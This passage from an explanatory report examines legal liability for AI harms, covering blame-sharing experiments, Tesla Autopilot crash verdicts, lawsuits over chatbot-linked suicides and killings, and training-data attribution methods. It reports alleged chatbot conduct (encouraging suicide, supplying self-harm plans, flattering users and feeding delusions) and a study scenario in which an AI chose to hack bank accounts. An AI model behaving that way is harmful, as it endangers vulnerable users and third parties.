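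Nguyen and colleagues call this movement "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. By the first measure, all the AI's fault should go to the deployer, so P033's answer leaks 25 points, 15 to the victim and 10 to the user. Participants leaked blame to the victim or user in 71 (73 per cent) of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI.

The second measure allows for scaling up the remaining shares to total 100 per cent once the AI is removed. The victim's original 10 per cent becomes 10 ÷ 0.85, or 11.8 per cent, and the user's 35 per cent becomes 41.2. P033 gave them 25 and 45, so about 17 points of blame still leaked, while none leaked in P099's answer. By this stricter measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27 per cent.

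The smaller figure is the better guide to how often people treat victims and users unfairly. The larger one counts P099 as a problem, although American courts commonly do the same with the share of a defendant who cannot pay. Even the smaller figure may be partly noise, because some people may have changed their minds anyway, and the experiment had no comparison group that answered the first question twice with the AI still included. Real jurors also hear from lawyers and discuss the case with each other.

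Another result bears more directly on *Benavides*. Before dividing the fault, participants answered yes-or-no questions about each party, such as whether it had caused the harm and could have prevented it. When these answers made one party look worse than another, participants gave the worse-looking party at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of comparisons, compared with 58 per cent if the shares were shuffled at random. But when the answers made two parties look the same, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37 per cent of comparisons, compared with 27 per cent at random.

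People seem fairly good at judging who was more at fault but poor at judging by how much. If the Miami jurors were similar, we can be somewhat confident that McGee deserved more blame than Tesla, but much less confident that Tesla's share was 33 per cent rather than 23 or 43. Tesla would have owed $29.7 million in compensation at 23 per cent and $55.5 million at 43 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues want deployers and users who have been careless with generative AI to be jointly and severally liable. The victim could then collect from the deployer any share of the damages that had shifted to a user who could not pay. Few participants in the third phase invented a little fault for a rich company to make it pay for everything, as jurors might under such a rule. Among participants who learned of a rule with a sharp threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 where participants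 did not learn of one. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10 per cent to exactly the 51 per cent that triggered full liability, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the case. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect for some of the rules.

Joint and several liability would not help when blame shifts to the victim, because victims bear their own share. A better remedy might be to treat the AI like an employee. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer, and the court added the two. If a jury could name the AI on the verdict form and the judge then added its share to the deployer's, the deployer would bear 55 per cent under P033's first answer, and none of the AI's share would shift to the victim.

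### More autonomy, less blame for the user

The way a case describes an AI system can also change whom people blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about an AI that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. They gave the user and the AI separate ratings, from 0 to 100, for how much each had caused the losses.

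When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the average rating was 82 for the user and 62 for the AI. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the user's rating fell to 51 and the AI's rose to 80. The ratings changed little, to 48 and 78, when the AI had also chosen the goal, so the important difference was whether the AI had chosen the means. Mentioning the AI's developer in the story reduced the ratings for the user but not for the AI.

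These ratings were of a deliberate crime and may not apply to a car that fails to brake. Research on driving is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had made mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more.

If the pattern does hold for cars, lawyers have a good reason to argue over what kind of thing Autopilot is. Tesla describes it as an aid that follows the driver's instructions, which would put more blame on the driver. The plaintiffs quoted advertising in which the car drives itself. Suing the manufacturer may also lower the driver's share of the blame by reminding jurors that the manufacturer exists, even though neither the choice of defendant nor the description of Autopilot has much to do with how the crash happened.

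### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the human closest to an automated system, who she worried would be blamed even with little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

*People v. Riad*, a California criminal case, is a common example. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla, with Autopilot on, left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people in it. Prosecutors charged Riad with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest, and the judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

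A criminal court cannot assign a defendant a share of the guilt for a killing, such as 67 per cent. If prosecutors charge only the driver, a conviction does not show whether anyone else contributed. A civil jury in a case like Riad's could have assigned some of the fault to the manufacturer, as the Miami jury did.

Not every such driver is a scapegoat. Riad and McGee both had a duty to watch the road, and McGee also had his foot on the accelerator and eleven seconds in which to look up. Elish's term fits better when the person has no realistic chance to prevent the harm, for example because the system hands back control a second before the impact. McGee's Autopilot did switch itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash, but he had already missed many chances to prevent it.

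The British protection for the user-in-charge directly addresses this problem, but its effectiveness depends on how long the car gives people to take over. Someone who has been reading for an hour may need a while to understand what is happening. If the regulator approves too short a period, the user-in-charge will become legally responsible again before they can respond effectively.

### Careless drivers and bad roads

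Critics could reply that drivers will take less care if someone else is always held responsible for the crash. The best evidence for this comes from no-fault car insurance, which probably increased road deaths by about 6 per cent. But those drivers were in full control of their cars. When a car is driving itself and the law allows the person inside to stop watching, shifting responsibility can do little to make that person less careful. The danger of carelessness is greatest in cars like McGee's, which do most of the driving but still need supervision, and British law leaves the driver responsible for those.

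Making the company pay could even make drivers more careful. McGee knew he was responsible but still ignored 23 strikeouts. A longer lockout might have changed his behaviour when the threat of liability had not, and only Tesla could impose one. A manufacturer has more reason to impose longer lockouts if it expects to pay for such crashes.

Tesla (2025) concludes the opposite. Its lawyers argued after the trial that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that companies will abandon such features if juries punish them for what those few do. The Chamber of Commerce calls the verdict an "innovation tax" and points out that a car designed to brake for hazards outside its lane might brake for no reason and be hit from behind.

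That is a fair objection to requiring more automatic braking, but a much weaker one to a longer lockout, which would not make the car stop unexpectedly. The jury gave a single figure of 33 per cent without saying how much of Tesla's liability came from the braking, the lockout or the lack of a camera, so the company cannot easily tell which to change first.

Another criticism of naming one company is that it hides the contribution of roads, maps and other cars. Card Sound Road had no lighting for most of its length, and other drivers had run the same stop sign. But dividing the fault did not reveal this either, because the jury assigned all of it to McGee and Tesla and none to whoever designed or maintained the junction. Perhaps they deserved none, since McGee accepted that the signs were visible, but a jury divides fault only among the parties that the lawyers put in front of it.

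In Britain the insurer has a reason to look for others at fault, because it can recover money from them, but it will do so only when the claim is worth more than it costs to prove. Suppose an out-of-date map accounts for a fifth of the blame for a crash that costs the insurer £40,000. The insurer could claim £8,000 from the map's supplier, but it will not bother if proving the error costs £30,000. If the same thing happens in 500 crashes, the supplier avoids £4 million of liability and has little reason to correct the map.

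An insurer that covered many of those cars might notice the pattern and bring one large claim. The 2024 Act also provides for government inspectors, who will investigate crashes to reduce future risk, not to establish blame. They could identify a bad map or a badly lit junction as a factor in hundreds of crashes without having to decide what percentage of any one crash it caused.

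## Lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

Nobody intended the crash on Card Sound Road, but in many of the American lawsuits over chatbots, a user deliberately killed themselves or someone else. The families mostly rely on product liability law, which does not require them to prove what the company was thinking or why its model produced a particular sentence. They still have to prove that the product contributed to each death, and no chatbot case appears to have reached trial on that issue by early December 2026.

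### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, describes what followed, taking his mother's allegations as true because the case was at an early stage. Sewell grew attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged affectionate messages with the chatbot, and died by suicide shortly afterwards.

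His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders and later paid to license the company's model. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the claims for product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices proceed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury compared the app with the other possible causes of Sewell's death.

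That comparison would have been difficult. Sewell was diagnosed after he began using the app, so the app may have made him ill, or an already developing illness may have drawn him to it. Conway did not have to choose between these explanations, because she was deciding only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would support a claim.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, and OpenAI argues the same about ChatGPT, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If OpenAI wins this argument, the families will have to rely mainly on negligence.

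American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. In 2002, for example, a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims against the makers of video games and films that had allegedly led a teenager to kill. Conway therefore treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from the ideas it expressed. Garcia could complain that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content and imitated human habits such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

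This distinction works well for the missing age check, because a jury can assess it without judging any particular sentence. However, the app was rated as suitable for 12-year-olds, so an age check would have excluded Sewell only if the company had also raised the minimum age. The distinction works less well for the imitation of human habits. A game's writers compose each line, whereas a chatbot's developer shapes the model's tendencies and the model composes the lines. A family can therefore attribute almost any harmful sentence to a design choice, and the company can defend almost any design choice as expression.

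Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Her ruling does not bind the California courts, where most of the cases against OpenAI are pending.

### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, reports his parents' allegation that the chatbot encouraged him to harm himself and told him how. They sued in August 2025. Their amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, claims strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint over another death, makes the same four claims.

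In February 2026 a judge put the Raines' case and 11 others under common management, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. By December there were 33 coordinated cases.

| Case | Main allegation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Character.AI's design drew a 14-year-old into a harmful attachment | Settled |
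| Raine | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide | Pending in San Francisco |
| Habib | ChatGPT persuaded a healthy 15-year-old that life was suffering | Pending in San Francisco |
| Soelberg | ChatGPT fed a man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself | Separate state and federal cases pending |
| Florida State University | ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case |
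| Florida attorney general | ChatGPT is dangerous and contributed to shootings and suicides | Pending |
| Eight other attorneys general | OpenAI made false claims about safety | Pending |

Coordination lets one judge settle questions the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product. The lawyers who requested it argued that their eight cases involved the same product and even the same version. But the people were very different. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases involved deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. A ruling that the design was defective would help all of these families but would not establish why any one person died.

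### What makes a chatbot defective

Under the consumer-expectations test, one of two ways to prove a design defect in California, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test requires little technical evidence, since jurors can consider whether parents would expect a homework aid to help a child plan a suicide. But California courts apply it only to products familiar enough for people to have formed such expectations, and OpenAI could argue that people have no settled expectations of a chatbot that will discuss almost anything.

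The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states leave the burden of proof with the plaintiff. California's rule helps families in much the same way as the European presumption of a defect, but families must first prove causation.

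The Raines propose a safer design that OpenAI already uses for another purpose. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT blocks requests for copyrighted material but that OpenAI chose not to block conversations about self-harm. The copyright block is good evidence that blocking is technically possible, but weaker evidence that it would do more good than harm, because ending every conversation that mentions suicide would also cut off people looking for help. A design that refused only to help with a suicide plan, and directed the user to a crisis line, would be much easier to defend.

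Other plaintiffs object to features that keep people talking, such as remembering intimate details, human mannerisms, flattery and constant availability. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a claim that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of Zane Shamblin, 23, after an upgrade to GPT-4o. If the previous model flattered users less, it could serve as the safer alternative, and the jury could compare two products that people had used.

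After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents whose teenager may be in distress. California courts let plaintiffs in strict liability cases use later improvements like these as evidence that a safer design was possible.

A family suing for failure to warn must prove that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers. She had taken away his phone, which suggests that she would have acted on a warning. But he found the phone and went straight back to the chatbot, so a jury could also conclude that her intervention would have come too late.

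### Would the person have died anyway?

A family in California must show that the defect was a "substantial factor" in the death. The state's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. OpenAI therefore cannot win just by pointing to depression, bullying or trouble at home. The instruction usually includes the but-for test, but courts can leave it out when two causes were each enough to cause the harm, like the two dosing errors.

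A ChatGPT user's suicide is, by itself, almost no evidence that the chatbot caused it. The plaintiffs' lawyers say ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly nine per 100,000 people a year, about 63,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

Suppose researchers could measure the effect. Let r₀ be the risk of suicide without the chatbot and r₁ the risk with it. If the chatbot prevents no deaths, the share of deaths among its users that would not otherwise have happened is

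(r₁ − r₀) / r₁.

If a chatbot raises the yearly risk of death among healthy teenagers from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, it accounts for 80 per cent of their deaths. If it raises the risk among severely ill people from 2 per cent to 3 per cent, it accounts for only a third of their deaths, so on these statistics alone every family in this group would lose. Yet the chatbot adds 250 times as much risk for each ill person as for each teenager. The usual standard of proof is therefore least helpful to the families of the users whom a chatbot can endanger most.

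This may be why the lawyers for Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died in April 2026, emphasise his good health. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. It is harder to prove causation for a Californian with bipolar disorder who, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, claims that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The law makes a defendant pay for all the harm it causes to an unusually vulnerable person, but that person must still prove that the defendant caused it.

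Chat logs can make up for weak statistics because they record one person's conversations. They show who first raised the subject of death, whether the user was still undecided, and how the chatbot replied when the user described a plan. Habib's family alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. That count shows how persistent the theme was, but it is much less relevant to causation than the allegation that Mathias asked whether he should kill himself and ChatGPT did not end the conversation. A company can use the same logs to show that a user had suicidal thoughts before the first conversation, or ignored repeated advice to seek help.

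Chat logs cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Engineers can replay a conversation with a safer version of the model and see how the answers change, but they cannot test how the person would have responded to the new answers. Evidence on that question will have to come from psychiatrists, relatives and whatever else the person wrote.

Bloomberg Law's *Causation in Social Media Torts Won't Flummox Courts* (2026) notes that courts handled similar problems in tobacco cases, where smokers had other illnesses and habits that could also explain their disease. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* adds that a jury has now applied product liability reasoning to the design of an algorithm. Both suggest that judges will let juries decide causation. They are weaker evidence of who will win, since tobacco plaintiffs could rely on decades of research into how much smoking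 raises the risk of cancer.

### When a person chose the final act

Even if a suicide would not have happened without the chatbot, a court may decide that the person's own choice makes the company's contribution too remote for liability. Courts traditionally took this view when the defendant had only been careless. They made exceptions when the defendant was a hospital or someone else with custody of the person, or when the defendant's wrong left the person unable to resist the impulse.

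Garcia conceded that Character Technologies had no physical custody of Sewell. Conway relied instead on a Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and is in a position to control it, has a duty to reduce it. The complaint alleged that the defendants knew the dangers before they released the app, which was enough at that stage. But Conway was deciding whether the company owed Sewell a duty of care, and a jury could accept that it did and still find that the app did not cause his death.

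The plaintiffs have a strong argument about choice. If a chatbot's design is unsafe because it may push a suicidal user towards death, it would be odd to excuse the company when a user dies that way. The California Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to win it forced another driver off the road and killed him. The teenagers chose to speed, but the court held the station liable because its contest had foreseeably encouraged them to do so.

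OpenAI can point to *McCollum v. CBS*, a 1988 case in which a California appeals court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's music had caused a young man's suicide. One of the court's reasons was that the death was not a foreseeable result of releasing a record. But unlike a record, a chatbot composes its replies to what each user types. A chatbot case is closer to the radio contest if the user described a plan and the chatbot helped improve it, and closer to *McCollum* if the chatbot only discussed a sad book.

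A company can be a legal cause of a suicide, but liability depends heavily on what the person disclosed and how the product responded. Liability is easier to establish when the person did not mean to die. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive. They will have to show that she followed the schedule and that this led to her death, but no deliberate act of self-harm came between the advice and her death.

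### Shootings and other harm to third parties

Never having used the chatbot does not by itself prevent a shooting victim from bringing a claim in Florida, which has let injured bystanders sue under strict liability since 1976. Such a claim is difficult because the gunman chose to act and knew much more about the plan than anyone else did.

A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

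The argument about duty has some support in a 1976 California Supreme Court ruling that a therapist whose patient threatens a particular person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a Florida appeals court refused to adopt this rule in 1991, and a company with hundreds of millions of users sees many violent remarks from novelists, gamers and people who are merely angry. Reporting them all would invade many people's privacy and probably overwhelm the police.

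A claim for defective design avoids much of this difficulty. The plaintiff can argue that ChatGPT should have refused to help, which would not have required anyone to identify the victims or call the police. She would still have to prove that a refusal would have made a difference to someone who could have found the same information elsewhere. Her chances are better if the logs contain encouragement or detailed planning rather than only general facts about weapons.

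OpenAI can less easily claim ignorance once someone has complained about a particular user. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a California judge ordered the company in April 2026 to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended. His former girlfriend said that she was in immediate danger and that he would use ChatGPT to plan threats. The judge could restrict his access before anyone had established what the chatbot had contributed, and this restriction is probably more useful to her than damages after an attack.

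The same conversations can also raise two separate causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that a state case concerns the chatbot's role in the killing and a federal case its role in his suicide. In April a federal judge refused to halt the federal case because the state case might not resolve everything in it. A jury could reasonably find that the chatbot reinforced Soelberg's delusions about his mother, but that he killed himself because he had just killed her.

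### Misuse and the company's state of mind

In November 2025, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025). Bloomberg reporter Rachel Metz quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

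Manufacturers are generally responsible for misuse they could have foreseen. A term of use that forbids users to discuss self-harm is therefore an awkward defence, since it suggests that the company expected them to do so. But a jury can still reduce an award because of the user's own conduct. Suppose a jury values a death at $10 million and puts 60 per cent of the fault on the person who died. In California the family would receive $4 million. In Florida the family could receive nothing, because a 2023 law generally bars recovery by anyone more than half at fault. Percentages as imprecise as those the jurors produced in the *Benavides* trial could therefore decide whether a family is paid at all.

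Under strict liability, the Raines need to show ChatGPT's answer, the design that allowed it and a safer design that would have prevented it. They do not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted to hurt Adam or knew he was in danger, or find the training examples that led ChatGPT to answer as it did. California law also bars OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously.

Many of the plaintiffs are making claims that depend on the company's state of mind, even though strict liability does not require it. Half of the first eight cases include a claim that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a law, and the lawyers' petition cites California's criminal provisions on involuntary manslaughter and aiding a suicide. Habib's lawyers allege that OpenAI deliberately encouraged his suicide. Families who want punitive damages must also prove malice or similar misconduct. If they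 succeed, they could win more money and expose how OpenAI made its decisions, but the trials will be longer and harder to win than they would be under strict liability alone.

### State lawsuits over safety claims

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that the state's attorney general wants to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable and that penalties could run into billions of dollars. In October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia brought similar cases. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge in these cases is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The complaints also accuse the company of collecting children's data without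 proper consent.

These cases may avoid the hardest causal question, because a state can usually seek penalties for deceiving consumers without proving that the deception caused any particular injury. Garcia's private claim for deceptive trade practices, by contrast, required her to show that the deception had caused actual damage. The Habib family would have to show that a truthful statement about ChatGPT's risks would have kept Mathias from using it.

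A false advertising case mainly gives a company a reason to be more careful about what it promises. OpenAI could comply by making ChatGPT safer or by describing the same product more cautiously. Penalties also normally go to the state, so a family might receive nothing from a successful case that described its child's death.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December it said a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

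If 20 families each held an unpaid award of $10 million against a company with $32 million, they could receive at most 16 cents on the dollar, and less after secured lenders and bankruptcy lawyers were paid. The prospect of bankruptcy also gives the company less reason to be careful beforehand, much as the cap on nuclear liability does for reactor operators, because a company with only $32 million to lose can ignore the other $168 million. Better rules on defects or causation affect whether a family wins, but they cannot increase the amount it can collect.

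A second defendant with more money can help a plaintiff. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) explains that Conway let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component and for aiding Character Technologies. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that Conway inferred what Google knew from concerns its employees had raised in 2021, without evidence of what it did about them later. This objection weakens the aiding claim, which depends on knowledge, much more than the component claim. Even if both claims had succeeded, Google would probably have owed only its own share, as Tesla did in Miami.

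The buyer will keep the service running. Buyers in such sales usually take a business free of its old debts, so anyone with an unpaid claim has to seek payment from the bankrupt company. The auction also affects the evidence. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, and Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. That protects children's privacy, but a family that has not yet sued will need someone to preserve those chats, since they may be the only record of what the chatbot told its child.

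## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

Developers can sometimes trace a model's habit to a decision they made during training. Tracing a single answer to a single document is much harder, but a court would have to do it before making a data supplier or the author of a web page pay. Training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples changed a model's behaviour, works well on small models but is much less reliable on the huge collections of text from which a model learns its general knowledge. The families suing over chatbots do not need to find the training examples that led to a harmful answer, and only the developer has the records needed to look for them.

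### Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. Later models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures even more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced the habit to a reward it had used in training.

Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Some of the difference probably came from the instructions given to the model in every Nerdy conversation, which were to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world.

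The company then examined reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. It compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, the score meant to encourage a nerdy style was higher for answers containing those words. OpenAI had applied this score only alongside the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, mentions of the creatures also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, reusing answers generated during training as examples for further training had reinforced the habit.

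Because OpenAI compared answers to the same task, the difference in scores cannot be due to nerdy users asking more about fantasy games. But OpenAI does not report training an otherwise identical model without the reward, which would directly test whether the reward was a but-for cause. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. Retiring the personality also removed the playful instructions, so it does not isolate the effect of the reward.

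Outsiders saw little of this. OpenAI had added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the business school professor Ethan Mollick could only assume from the instruction that the model would "otherwise mention goblins a lot". An outsider could have learned a little more by asking ChatGPT the same questions under each personality and counting the goblins. But only OpenAI had the reward scores, the mention rates during training and the fine-tuning data. Even OpenAI did not find the cause until GPT-5.5 was in training. That model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

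If the goblins had been dangerous, this finding would have helped a plaintiff more than the name of a training document would, because the reward was OpenAI's design choice and training without it is an obvious candidate for a safer design.

### Training the model again

To test whether a document caused a behaviour, a developer could remove it, retrain the model from scratch and see what changes. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining, a form of ablation (removing one input and measuring how the output changes). In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) call it infeasible for large language models because it takes a new training run for every example.

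Suppose a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time, costs $100 million to train on a billion documents. Testing one suspicious document would cost $100 million, ten times the child's loss in the dosing case. Testing all billion documents would cost $100 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual output.

One retraining might not settle the question anyway, because training involves chance. A model usually starts from random numbers and sees its data in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore distinguishes between how newly trained models would behave on average without an example and how one specific model would have behaved without it. A court would want to know about the specific model that gave the nurse the dose. To find out, the developer would have to repeat the original run with the same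 starting numbers and the same order of data, changing only the document.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- z is a training example, and z′ is the output under investigation.
- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. A low loss on z′ means that the model is likely to produce it.
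- ∇L(z) is the gradient for the training example. It lists how much the loss on z would change if each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rose slightly. ∇L(z′) is the same list for the output, and the ᵀ turns it on its side so that the two can be multiplied.
- H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the average training loss curves around the model's final parameters. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the gradient for z into an estimate of how the parameters would shift if z were missing.

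Dividing the score by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on z′ would rise if z were removed. For example, a toy model might have one parameter, 1,000 training examples, gradients of 2 and 3, and a curvature of 4. The score is then 2 × 3 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so removing z would raise the loss on z′ by about 0.0015. A positive score means the example made the output more likely.

A real model may have billions of parameters, which would give H billions of rows and columns, making it far too large to invert. Researchers therefore use approximations, the crudest of which leaves H out. The formula also assumes that training continued until the loss reached its lowest point, but developers usually stop before that, so even an exact calculation might not match the effect of retraining.

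The output z′ can be a general behaviour as well as a single answer. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence for any behaviour that researchers can express as a smooth numerical measure. In the dosing case, an expert could look for the documents that increased the assistant's general tendency to recommend double doses, which would be more informative than analysing one reply.

### How accurate the estimates are

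Researchers usually test these methods by removing a random group of examples, 1 per cent of the training data, retraining the model and recording how the loss on a chosen output changes. They repeat this with many random groups and compare the changes with the method's predictions. For an influence function, the prediction is the sum of the removed examples' scores. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

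Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards through every step of training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use the same calculation as a benchmark for estimates that need less computation. These estimates cover 500 outputs with only 50 or 100 passes through training.

| Source | Model | Training traced | Exact method | Cheaper methods |
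|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, a language model with over 2 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 0.97 | No better than chance |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Small image classifier | Full training | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model with 92 million parameters | Fine-tuning on 2,048 examples | 0.995 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| Chen and colleagues | Image classifier with 10 million parameters | Full training | 0.91 | 0.34 to 0.45 |

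The near-perfect results for language models cover only fine-tuning, the short extra training that adapts an existing model, and not the much longer pretraining in which the model first learns from billions of words. Tracing one output with the exact method costs three to five times as much as the training being traced. For a model that cost $100 million to train, explaining one harmful answer would cost $300 million to $500 million. But if a deployer had spent $2,000 fine-tuning the dosing assistant, an expert could trace an answer through that stage for $10,000 or less, which is reasonable in a $10 million case.

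A high score shows only that a method can predict the small changes in loss caused by removing random training examples. A court would need to know whether the assistant would have recommended a different dose, and the loss can rise a little without changing the recommendation. The predictions also get worse as more data is removed. On Chen and colleagues' image classifier, the exact method's score fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5 per cent of the data instead of 1 per cent.

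Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining, using models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that seemed to support certain facts. For the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. They then took the facts that only the first model had learned and checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. At best, 35 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and many of the others mentioned only one.

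Their retraining results make it even harder to blame a document. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the facts that its data supported. The second model, trained without the supporting sentences, failed on only 261 of these and still got roughly 400 right. The filter may have missed some paraphrases, or the model may have worked out the answers from related text. Either way, the model often learned a fact even after its obvious sources were removed. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame".

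### Two pages with the same mistake

Suppose web pages A and B both list double the correct dose, and either page alone is enough to make the assistant repeat the error. Neither page is a but-for cause of the overdose, just as neither doubling was in the dosing case, so leave-one-out retraining would give both a score of zero.

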